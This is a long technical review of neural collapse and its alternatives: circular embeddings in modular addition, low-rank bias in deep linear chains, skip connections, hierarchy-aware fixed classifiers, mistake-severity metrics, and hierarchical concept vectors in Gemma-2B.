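Addition modulo 97 works like addition on a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 = 3. The network receives two numbers as one-hot vectors and chooses the answer from 97 classes. Each pair of numbers has one correct answer, and each answer is correct for exactly 97 of the 9,409 possible pairs, so the classes are balanced. Collapse theory therefore predicts a simplex in 96 dimensions. Tan and colleagues instead found circles in two dimensions, both for the classifier vectors and for the token embeddings, the vectors the network learns for the input numbers.

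Such a circle has a frequency m and places the number k at mk/97 of a full turn. With m = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours. With m = 40, the number 1 is 148° from 0, and the nearest neighbours of 0 are 17 and 80. Tan and colleagues reordered the numbers before plotting the embeddings, so their plot doesn't show that consecutive numbers were neighbours. At every frequency, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference. For example, the distance from 3 to 5 equals the distance from 60 to 62, but differs from the distance from 3 to 6.

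### Classifier first, embeddings second

Tan and colleagues start from the observation that the classifier vectors end up in a plane. They assume that the vectors have equal length and that the features align with them, so only the angles are left to optimise. They argue that cross-entropy is then lowest when the vectors are evenly spaced, like the corners of a regular polygon with 97 sides. Their proof has a gap, because it uses an inequality that holds for classes whose total similarity to the others rises but not for classes whose total similarity falls. The conclusion is still plausible, since Jiang and colleagues' theory gives the same polygon at low temperatures.

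The plane then constrains the embeddings. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature is

(1/τ) Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k,

where τ is the temperature, p_k is the predicted probability of answer k, and y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. This is a weighted sum of classifier vectors. If they all lie in one plane, training can push the feature only within that plane. The same is true of the embeddings if the feature is a linear function of their sum. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks any part of an embedding that lies outside the plane.

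This argument assumes that the classifier settles first. The gradient for a classifier vector is also a weighted sum of features, so features in a plane would constrain the classifier in the same way. To support the assumed order, Tan and colleagues rely on earlier studies of training and on a difference in how often the vectors change. Every example updates all the classifier vectors, whereas an embedding changes only when its number occurs, which happens in about 2% of the pairs.

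If the feature's angle is the average of the two embeddings' angles, the embeddings must be evenly spaced. Since 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer, the angles of 3 and 5 must add up to twice the angle of 4. The step from 3 to 4 is therefore the same as the step from 4 to 5, and so on around the circle. Tan and colleagues prove that only such arrangements minimise the main term of the loss if all features have the same length.

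However, the sum of two vectors cannot meet these assumptions for every pair. In the solution, the embeddings go around the circle twice as fast as the classifier vectors, so 0 and 48 have almost the same embedding. The pairs 0 + 0 and 0 + 48 then have almost the same feature, although the classifier vectors for the answers 0 and 48 point in nearly opposite directions. A purely additive network would get about half of all pairs wrong. The nonlinear layer of a real network must therefore do something the model leaves out.

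### What the circle costs and saves

To explain why the network learns a circle rather than a simplex, Tan and colleagues add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss and compare the totals for the two arrangements. All classifier vectors have length 1 in both.

For a large number of classes K, the circle's loss is higher than the simplex's by log I₀(1/τ), where I₀ is a modified Bessel function. At τ = 1 this gap is 0.236, regardless of K. The penalty is λ times the nuclear norm of the classifier matrix, which is √(2K) for the circle and √(K(K−1)) for the simplex. For 97 classes, these norms are 13.9 and 96.5, so the circle has the lower total of loss and penalty when λ is above 0.236/82.6, or about 0.0029. This threshold falls as 1/K because the difference between the norms grows in proportion to K.

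These formulas are correct, but the conclusion depends on the choice of penalty. Ordinary weight decay on a single classifier matrix penalises the sum of the squared vector lengths, which is K in both arrangements. The nuclear norm is appropriate if the classifier is a product of two matrices with weight decay on each, as Tan and colleagues assume.

Fixing the vector lengths matters too. At τ = 1, the correct answer has a probability of only 2.2% on the circle and 2.8% in the simplex, so neither describes a trained network. Because neighbours on the circle are only 3.7° apart, the scores there would need to be about 200 times as large as those in the simplex to give the correct answer a probability of 90%, and larger scores usually require larger weights.

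Tan and colleagues also describe the circle as the global optimum above the threshold, although they compare it only with the simplex. A network could instead give each number a position on several circles with different frequencies. At the threshold, five circles have about half the total cost of either candidate:

| Arrangement of 97 numbers | Dimensions | Extra loss | Nuclear norm | Extra loss + penalty at λ = 0.00286 |
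|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 96 | 0 | 96.5 | 0.276 |
| Five circles | 10 | 0.050 | 31.1 | 0.139 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.236 | 13.9 | 0.276 |

One circle gives a lower loss than two only when λ is above about 0.02. Above about 0.05, putting half the numbers at one point and half at the opposite point gives an even lower loss, but makes most of them indistinguishable.

### From one circle to the simplex

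Other studies of modular addition find that networks use several frequencies. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that, under a particular limit on weight size, the one-hidden-layer networks with the largest margin (the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong one) use every frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends this to sums of more than two numbers. A network trained to add four numbers modulo 47 used all frequencies almost equally.

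If all the frequencies have equal weight, the result is exactly a simplex. Addition modulo 7 is small enough to show this, because it has only three different frequencies:

| Circles | Cosine of 0 with 1 | Cosine of 0 with 2 | Cosine of 0 with 3 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| Two | 0.20 | −0.56 | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| Three | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

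Each added circle increases the margin, and the last one makes all the angles equal. A network could therefore compute with a circle in every neuron and still have equiangular classes.

Trained networks may stop in between. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that about ln n randomly chosen frequencies are enough to make the correct answer stand out among n numbers. For 97 numbers, that is four or five frequencies. The number of frequencies may also depend on how long the network trains. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network given numbers encoded with three frequencies of unequal strength learned the frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest.

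### Low rank in chains of layers

Deep networks can favour fewer dimensions even if the task has no algebraic structure. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, studied free features followed by a chain of weight matrices, with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on the squared size of every matrix. If the table of scores has singular values s_1, s_2 and so on, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to

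Σ s_i^(2/M),

where M is the number of matrices in the chain, counting the features as one. For two matrices, this is the nuclear norm. As M grows, every nonzero singular value contributes close to 1, so the penalty approaches the rank, which is the number of dimensions in use.

Garrod and Keating's main alternative to the simplex puts the classes in opposite pairs, each on its own axis. Cat and dog might be at the two ends of one axis, with oak and fern at the ends of another. The table gives the sum above for ten classes, with the scores scaled to a smallest margin of 1:

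| Arrangement of ten classes | Dimensions | 2 matrices | 3 matrices | 4 matrices | 10 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Opposite pairs | 5 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Regular polygon | 2 | 52.4 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 3.8 |

The simplex is the best arrangement with two matrices, the case Zhu and colleagues analysed. Garrod and Keating prove that the simplex is not the global optimum for three matrices and at least six classes, or for four or more matrices and at least four classes. The polygon needs more matrices to beat the simplex because its neighbouring classes are so close together. With 97 classes, it needs at least six. The network in Tan and colleagues' study has fewer than six, so the bias towards lower-dimensional arrangements would not alone explain a single circle there.

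*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) had already found a similar result for squared loss and layers with ReLU, the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. For ten classes, its alternative to the simplex gives each class a different pair of the letters A to E and uses one dimension per letter. Class AB has a cosine of 1/2 with AC and 0 with CD, as if AB and AC shared an attribute. In general, K classes need only about √(2K) dimensions before the final ReLU, which restores the rest. Features of the same class still coincide at the optimum, so NC1 holds even though NC2 fails.

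They also tested real networks by attaching five plain layers to a ResNet-20. With strong weight decay, the class means in the third added layer spanned 8 or 9 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST, instead of 10. With weaker weight decay or wider layers, training often produced collapse instead, even though collapse has a higher regularized loss.

### Depth without a penalty

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows that the same preference appears without any penalty. The scores can then grow forever, and arrangements that produce large scores from small matrices have the advantage. A chain of matrices amplifies a few dimensions more effectively than many. With ten classes and three weight matrices after the features, arranging the classes in five opposite pairs gives a score table 2.4 times as large as the simplex does, for matrices of the same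 size. As the depth goes to infinity, the best arrangement is a regular polygon, at least among solutions that meet certain symmetry conditions.

The preference also affects the start of training. Garrod and colleagues analysed specially structured starting weights, for which each small singular value a of the score table grows at a rate proportional to a^(2L/(L+1)), where L is the number of weight matrices. For L = 1, all the values grow by the same percentage. For larger L, bigger values grow by a higher percentage, so a few dimensions can dominate before the network has learned much.

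Several effects favour the simplex. In a very wide network with random starting weights, training initially moves the scores almost straight towards a simplex, so the singular values begin nearly equal and there is little difference to amplify. Garrod and Keating also showed that, with a weak penalty, training can get stuck in a simplex because the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction from it. As a network gets wider, the set of weights that produce a simplex also grows faster than the sets for lower-rank arrangements. Garrod and Keating suggest, but do not prove, that this makes collapse easier to find.

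### Why skip connections change the answer

Súkeník and colleagues proved in 2025 that the best solutions in very deep ResNets and transformers are nearly collapsed. This differs from their 2024 result because of skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Suppose a chain of L layers has to multiply a number by e, about 2.72. Without skip connections, each layer needs a weight slightly above 1, so the squared weights add up to more than L. With skip connections, a layer with weight x multiplies by 1 + x, and x = 1/L is approximately enough, so the squared weights add up to only about 1/L. For 100 layers, the penalty on squared weights is about 102 without skip connections and 0.01 with them.

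Every dimension therefore adds to the penalty at every layer of a plain network, whereas a deep residual network can carry all K−1 dimensions with almost no penalty. The penalty on the final classifier still matters, and layer normalisation fixes the length of the features, so the simplex is again the best arrangement. Garrod and colleagues point out that most of Papyan and colleagues' networks had skip connections, and that VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse.

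The theorem holds under a constant penalty only if each block has one linear layer between skip connections. With the more usual two layers, getting the same effect requires multiplying two small weights, and the total penalty no longer vanishes with depth. Súkeník and colleagues therefore need a penalty that weakens as the network gets deeper. They give a dataset for which collapse fails under a constant penalty, but the general case is open.

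The proof shows that the optimum is reachable in principle by moving the training examples into place one at a time, using a separate group of layers for each. Gradient descent need not find this solution, but in the experiments collapse did become stronger as depth increased from 2 to 34 blocks. The only language dataset consisted of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and two classes are too few to test whether similar classes end up equally far apart.

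The theorem also applies to modular addition if the training set contains every pair, since each pair has one answer and the classes are balanced. In a sufficiently deep transformer of the type the theorem covers, the best solution would then be close to a simplex. Tan and colleagues' explanation that the task itself favours a circle is incomplete, because the optimum also depends on the architecture and the penalty.

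### From numbers to natural categories

Modular addition shows that a network can learn relations between classes from one-hot labels alone. But those relations are unusually strict, because the rule that connects 3, 4 and 5 applies to every number and determines the answers to pairs the network has never seen. Networks trained on this task often memorise the training pairs and fail on new ones for a long time before accuracy on the new pairs suddenly rises, a pattern known as grokking. Tan and colleagues connect this rise to the formation of the circle. An image classifier, by contrast, can recognise new photographs of cats without placing cats near dogs.

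Low rank seems to have a different effect on images. Among 45 MNIST networks that Garrod and colleagues trained, those with a lower effective rank tended to generalise worse, which they attribute to smaller margins. For modular addition, a small margin matters less if the arrangement follows the rule that gives the answers.

Some concepts in language resemble modular arithmetic. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites reports that large language models use similar frequencies when they do arithmetic, and months and hours repeat in cycles. However, Karkada and colleagues derived the circular arrangement of months from how words co-occur, without assuming a preference for low rank.

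For categories such as animals and vehicles, low rank makes some angles unequal but doesn't determine which classes are close. Cat could end up opposite dog, further away than in a simplex. As in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with four classes in two dimensions, only the content of the images could favour a more meaningful layout. The ranks measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't show whether the images had this effect. Testing that would require comparing the real categories with shuffled class names in the same low-rank networks.

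## Hierarchical versions of collapse for labels in a taxonomy

Labels that encode the taxonomy can determine which classes end up close, which low rank alone does not. The theorems behind premise 4 assume labels in which all wrong classes are equally wrong. If the labels instead mark cat and dog as related, the same theory predicts a nested simplex.

### How the label encoding shapes the class means

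Massion and colleagues studied free features followed by a linear classifier, with squared loss and an arbitrary list of numbers as the label of each class. They proved that if the loss does not penalise the classifier's bias, the bias fits the average label, and the features and classifier vectors only have to fit the centred labels.

The second is that rotating all the labels rotates the classifier in the same way but leaves the features unchanged, so the features depend only on the inner products between labels. Rotation also explains why NC3 can fail, since the classifier vectors move while the class means do not. Massion and colleagues show that a weaker version of NC3 holds for every encoding with balanced classes. In this version, the classifier vectors match the class means after a rotation or reflection and rescaling.

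They leave open which encodings lead to a simplex. For a taxonomy, the answer follows from a short calculation. Take the table of centred labels, with one column per class, and compute its singular values. As in the theory of shared next words, penalising the squared size of the features and the classifier amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of the score table. With squared loss, this penalty reduces every singular value s to s − c, or to zero if s is smaller than c. The class means then have a variance proportional to s − c along the corresponding axis. Here

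c = K√(n λ_W λ_H),

where n is the number of examples per class, and λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on the classifier and the features.

Now give each label an extra entry for each superclass. The label for cat has a 1 for "cat" and a number a for "animal", and the label for dog has a 1 for "dog" and the same a for "animal". Oak and fern share an entry for "plant" in the same way. The contrast between animals and plants has a singular value of √(1 + 2a²), while the contrasts between cat and dog and between oak and fern keep a singular value of 1. The class means form a nested simplex:

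| Superclass entry a | Penalty c | Between-group share (α) | Cosine, cat and dog | Cosine, cat and oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | near 0 | 0.46 | −0.07 | −0.46 |
| 2 | near 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.61 | −0.81 |

In the last two rows, a stronger penalty makes the hierarchy more pronounced because it subtracts the same amount from every singular value, which shrinks the small ones by a larger fraction. Once c reaches 1, the class means of cat and dog coincide, and the network separates only animals from plants.

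Soft labels can also give α = 0.6 without extra entries when the penalty is weak. In this scheme, photographs of cats are labelled 2/3 cat and 1/3 dog, photographs of dogs are labelled the reverse, and the plants follow the same pattern. Ordinary label smoothing doesn't have this effect.

Since NC1 holds under any encoding, the hierarchy changes only the arrangement of the class means (NC2).

### Turning a tree into a classifier

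Another approach keeps one-hot labels but puts the taxonomy into the classifier. *Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Liang and Davis, 2023) computes the classifier vectors from a tree before training and keeps them fixed.

They measure the distance d_ij between two classes by the height of their lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both. Cat and dog meet at "animal", one level up, while cat and oak meet at the root, two levels up. A formula converts each distance into a target cosine:

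S_ij = (1 − s_min) · exp(−γ d_ij / d_max) + s_min,

where d_max is the height of the whole tree. The number γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and s_min is a lower bound for the cosines.

Not every table of cosines corresponds to an actual set of vectors. Four vectors cannot all point in opposite directions, for example. Liang and Davis therefore try values of s_min between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.02 and choose the lowest for which the table is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. They then factorise the table as S = QDQᵀ, with the eigenvectors in Q and the eigenvalues in D, and set

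W = U D^(1/2) Qᵀ,

where U is a random rotation. The columns of W have length 1 and exactly the cosines in S. They form the Hierarchy-Aware Frame.

Applied to cat, dog, oak and fern, the formula gives these arrangements:

| γ | Cosine, cat and dog | Cosine, cat and oak | α after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.53 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.45 | 0.46 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.41 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.35 | 0.37 |

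As γ grows, the frame approaches the plain simplex. For this small tree, subtracting the frame's average gives a nested simplex, and deeper trees add more levels of nesting.

The frame needs K dimensions, where K is the number of classes, and some of its coordinates are negative. Liang and Davis therefore give the network K channels and add a few layers that can output negative numbers.

### Why fixing the classifier is not enough

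Fixing the classifier vectors in a hierarchy doesn't guarantee that the features align with them. Suppose the four classifier vectors form a nested simplex with α = 0.6, and the features are free to move. After long training with cross-entropy, each feature approaches the direction that gives the largest margin over the closest competing class. For a cat, that class is dog, so the feature turns away from dog until it is 29° from the classifier vector for cat. The features of cats and dogs then have a cosine of −0.71, compared with −0.14 for cats and oaks, so cats are closer to oaks than to dogs, contrary to the taxonomy.

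Liang and Davis prevent this with a second loss. For an image of class y with feature h, it is

Σ_i (cos(w_i, h) − cos(w_i, w_y))², summed over all classes i.

The feature of a cat must therefore have the right similarity to the classifier vectors for dog and oak as well as to the one for cat. The loss is zero when h points in the same direction as w_y. Liang and Davis give this loss a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the dataset, and give the remaining weight to cross-entropy.

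In their experiments, adding the second loss made mistakes less severe on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, the average severity was 2.34 for an ordinary network, 2.37 for the fixed frame with cross-entropy alone, and 2.21 with the second loss added. On the other three datasets, the fixed frame alone helped a little and the second loss helped more.

### Accuracy and the severity of mistakes

Mistake severity is the height of the lowest common ancestor of the predicted and correct classes, averaged over the images the network gets wrong. In the four-class tree, mistaking a cat for a dog counts as 1, and mistaking a cat for an oak counts as 2. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) recommends thinking of the scale as logarithmic, because the number of classes in a category grows exponentially with its height.

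Liang and Davis tested their method on aircraft models, CIFAR-100, animal and plant species (iNaturalist 2019) and a subset of ImageNet (tieredImageNet-H). They trained five networks per method for 100 epochs, using a WideResNet for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 for the others. The table compares the frame with an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy:

| Dataset | Classes | Tree height | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, frame | Severity, ordinary | Severity, frame |
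|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 3 | 79.2% | 80.5% | 2.12 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 2.34 | 2.21 |
| iNaturalist | 1,010 | 7 | 70.7% | 70.9% | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| tieredImageNet-H | 608 | 12 | 73.6% | 74.0% | 6.94 | 6.89 |

Accuracy did not fall, so moving related classes closer together seems to do little harm in practice. Severity improved clearly on the first three datasets but only very slightly on the last.

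However, these results don't compare the frame with a simplex. The ordinary network learns its classifier vectors, and Liang and Davis found that its class means stayed further from a simplex than the new network's were from the frame. They did not test a classifier fixed in a simplex, which would show how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy and how much from fixing the classifier.

They expect a simplex classifier to make mostly random mistakes because its classes are equally far apart. But the feature of a misclassified photograph is usually far from its class mean. A photograph of a cat that looks like a dog can have a feature near the dog class mean, even when the class means are equiangular. In *Hypernym Bias*, ordinary ImageNet networks also made most of their mistakes within the correct superclass.

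A shuffled taxonomy would be another useful control, since the method can build a frame from any tree, including one that groups cat with oak. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with four classes in two dimensions suggests that such a tree would lower accuracy, but Liang and Davis used only real taxonomies.

### Averages that improve when a network makes more mistakes

A weakness of mistake severity is that it leaves out the images a network classifies correctly. Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 100 photographs, ten with a severity of 2 and ten with a severity of 1, for an average of 1.5. If it also starts misclassifying 20 cats as dogs, each with a severity of 1, the average falls to 1.25, even though the network still makes all its severe mistakes and its accuracy has dropped from 80% to 60%.

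*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found this pattern in two earlier methods, one based on soft labels and one on a hierarchical form of cross-entropy. With more weight on the hierarchy, the networks made about as many severe mistakes as an ordinary network but many more mild ones, so much of the apparent improvement came from the extra mistakes.

Averaging over all images, with a distance of 0 for correct answers, avoids the problem because every extra mistake raises the average. In the example, it rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The Hierarchy-Aware Frame also lowers this average, from 0.52 to 0.49 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.65 to 0.59 on iNaturalist, so extra mild mistakes do not explain its results.

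*Hier-COS* (2025), which builds hierarchy-aware features from orthogonal subspaces, argues that measures based on common ancestors are hard to compare between trees. For example, the severity of 6.94 on tieredImageNet-H mostly reflects the tree's 12 levels. The paper also requires consistency between levels, so a network that answers "dog" at the finest level must also answer "animal" at the level above.

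A network can also make better mistakes without its features containing a hierarchy. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation* leaves the trained network unchanged and applies the tree to its output probabilities, choosing the answer with the lowest expected distance from the correct class. Suppose cat and dog are 1 apart in the tree, each is 2 from oak, and the network gives oak a probability of 0.40, cat 0.35 and dog 0.25. Oak is the most likely class, but its expected distance is 1.20, compared with 1.15 for dog and 1.05 for cat, so the method answers "cat".

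In Liang and Davis's comparison, this method had little effect on how severe the top answer's mistakes were, but it greatly improved the rest of the ranking. On CIFAR-100, the average distance of the 20 highest-ranked classes from the correct one was 3.19 for the ordinary network, and 2.18 both for the same network with the new ranking and for the Hierarchy-Aware Frame. A hierarchical ranking is not evidence of hierarchical geometry, because the re-ranking takes its information about class similarity from the tree. It would put dog second for a photograph of a cat even if the network had collapsed to an exact simplex.

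### Concept vectors in Gemma

Language models aren't given a taxonomy, so any hierarchy in their vectors must come from the text they are trained on. Park and colleagues looked for such a hierarchy in the output embeddings of Gemma-2B. In their theory, adding the vector for "animal" to a context embedding should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between different animals. If it raised the odds of "cat" relative to "dog", the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "cat".

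Because scores are inner products, every animal word must have the same inner product with the "animal" vector. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that this product is zero for all other words. The "animal" vector also must not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so it must be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. By the same reasoning, the difference between "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to "animal". Each level of the tree therefore adds a component perpendicular to the vector for the level above.

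The simplices in their account need not have equal sides. Park, Choe and colleagues state in a poster on the same research, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, that the vectors of k categories form a simplex if, for every possible distribution over those categories, there is a context that can produce it.

On average, the intervention test gave the expected results. Adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds changed by a factor of three or more for many individual word pairs.

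A plain simplex would pass this test perfectly, even if the groups were arbitrary. For example, adding cat + oak − dog − fern to a feature raises the scores of cat and oak equally, so the odds between them don't change. Only the tests that use held-out words or shuffled vectors can show that Gemma's categories are more than arbitrary groups.

### Which results survive random word groups

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* showed that meaningless categories also form simplices and pass the right-angle test. The later version of Park and colleagues' paper includes several controls, most of which shuffle the output embeddings among the words. This keeps the structure of WordNet but assigns every word a random vector.

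As a first control, Park and colleagues tested whether concept vectors generalise to held-out words. For each of 593 noun categories, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and measured its inner products with the remaining 30%. On a scale where a full member of the category scores 1, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. In a simplex, a held-out member would score the same as any other word, so the difference between held-out and random words is good evidence against equal angles in Gemma.

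The test on held-out words may overstate how well the categories generalise. Park and colleagues added plurals and capitalised forms to each category, so "dog" could be among the words used for fitting and "Dogs" among those held out. The two may have similar vectors because they are forms of the same word. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would remove this possibility.

The second control concerns siblings, categories with the same parent. In Gemma, the vectors for siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" had clearly positive cosines, as expected if both contain the "animal" vector. After shuffling, the sibling vectors were nearly perpendicular. Parent and child vectors remained similar after shuffling because a parent category includes all of its children's words.

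That overlap also explains why shuffled vectors pass the right-angle test. To remove the overlap, Park and colleagues estimated every category from its own random 70% of words, so a parent's sample no longer contained every word in its child's sample. The original vectors stayed close to right angles, but the shuffled ones did not. They point out that a cosine of −0.2 is a large deviation from a right angle in so many dimensions.

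Perpendicular word vectors with no semantic structure would produce a deviation of about this size. If each concept vector is the average of its sampled word vectors, the expected cosine is about −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. When the words of a category share a strong common component, differences between the samples matter much less. The modified test therefore detects whether words in the same category are similar, which the original test could not.

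Park, replying to the critics, also disputes the example of joy and sadness. The critics' plot used vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, but they didn't estimate one for joy. When Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22. The two vectors are therefore mildly similar, as siblings under "emotion" should be, rather than perpendicular or opposite. The theory of shared next words would also predict some similarity, because opposites often occur in the same contexts ("she was filled with").

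Random word groups therefore reproduce the right angles and simplices, but not the similarity between siblings or the results on held-out words.

### How much hierarchy whitening can hide

Park and colleagues and Wang both point out that different geometries can give a model the same scores. Park and colleagues want the one in which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular, and they whiten the output embeddings to estimate it. Golechha and colleagues object that this requirement would also allow a geometry in which all concepts are perpendicular.

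The between-group share, α, shows how serious the objection is. After whitening, the vectors have the same variance in each of d dimensions. The centres of G groups span at most G − 1 dimensions, so α can be at most (G−1)/d. For random groups of equal size, the average α is (G−1)/(K−1).

The two values are equal when K = d + 1, the case where whitening produces an exact simplex. With Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, α can still be up to 125 times as large as it is for random groups.

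Whitening reduces the broadest distinctions the most. After whitening, a division of the vocabulary into two groups can account for at most 1/2,048 of the variance (about 0.05%), however much it accounted for before. A division into 100 categories can account for up to 4.8%. Someone looking for the top levels of a taxonomy should therefore also examine the unwhitened vectors, as Nava and Wyart did.

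### Tree distances in word statistics

The Hierarchy-Aware Frame makes similarity fall exponentially with distance in a tree. Nava and Wyart found much the same property in ordinary text. On average, the rate at which two nouns occurred together, relative to chance, fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. For their small tree of organisms, the fitted curve was 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · distance).

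In that tree, sibling leaves such as bird and fish are two steps apart, and leaves in different branches, such as bird and flower, are four. Using the fitted curve as the Gram matrix for the four leaves gives α = 0.37 after centring. This is almost the same arrangement as the four-class frame with γ = 5. Word statistics can therefore give a language model the kind of similarity table that Liang and Davis had to design.

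Nava and Wyart's explanation of the geometry relies on symmetry. In a regular binary tree, swapping the two branches below any node changes no distances. Each of the table's eigenvectors must therefore either depend only on how general a word is or contrast the two branches below a single node. The contrasts for different nodes are perpendicular, which produces right angles between levels without any requirement about interventions.

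The theory also explains why broad splits come first. The part of the table for a split in a small subtree is contained in the part for a split higher up. Adding rows and columns to such a table cannot lower its largest eigenvalue, so the leading contrast at a higher node has at least as much variance as the leading contrast at a node below it.

Real word pairs deviate from the average curve, and these deviations mix splits that have similar eigenvalues, so the right angles in a trained model should be only approximate. Nava and Wyart conclude that pairwise word statistics are enough to produce hierarchical geometry, without a special mechanism for representing hierarchies.

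Their theory covers word vectors and, by comparison, Gemma's output embeddings. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player". Park and colleagues' method cannot handle such names, and their whitening step works only at the last layer.

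Park and colleagues warn that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" may be hard for sparse autoencoders to separate, because they share a component and so point in similar directions. They suggest looking instead for "animal" and the differences "mammal − animal" and "bird − animal", which should be perpendicular to "animal".

### When siblings can form a simplex

Sibling classes can form a simplex within a hierarchy if they are interchangeable in the labels or contexts but distinct from classes in other groups. In the free-feature model with squared loss, the class means depend only on the inner products between labels. If swapping any two animals leaves those inner products unchanged, all animals must be equally far apart, but that distance need not equal the distance between an animal and a plant.

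Siblings in such an arrangement are still all equally similar. If cat, dog and horse are the only animals, cat is as close to horse as to dog. Representing the pets as more similar would require another level in the tree, with cat and dog in a smaller group. In a binary tree, every group has only two branches, so its simplex is a line segment and equal angles among siblings impose no restriction. All the information about similarity is in the sizes of the splits at different levels.

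Those sizes also determine whether the hierarchy is visible, because siblings form a simplex even when all classes are equally far apart. A taxonomy can be distinguished from the plain simplex only if its between-group share is clearly higher than that of shuffled groupings.

Sibling classes in real data are rarely fully interchangeable. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, for example, mixed bicycles with motorcycles but not with trains. In text, "cat" and "dog" share more contexts than "cat" and "horse" do. Distances between siblings in a trained model may therefore vary at every level, so that the nested simplex describes the average distances within and between groups but not the distances between individual pairs.
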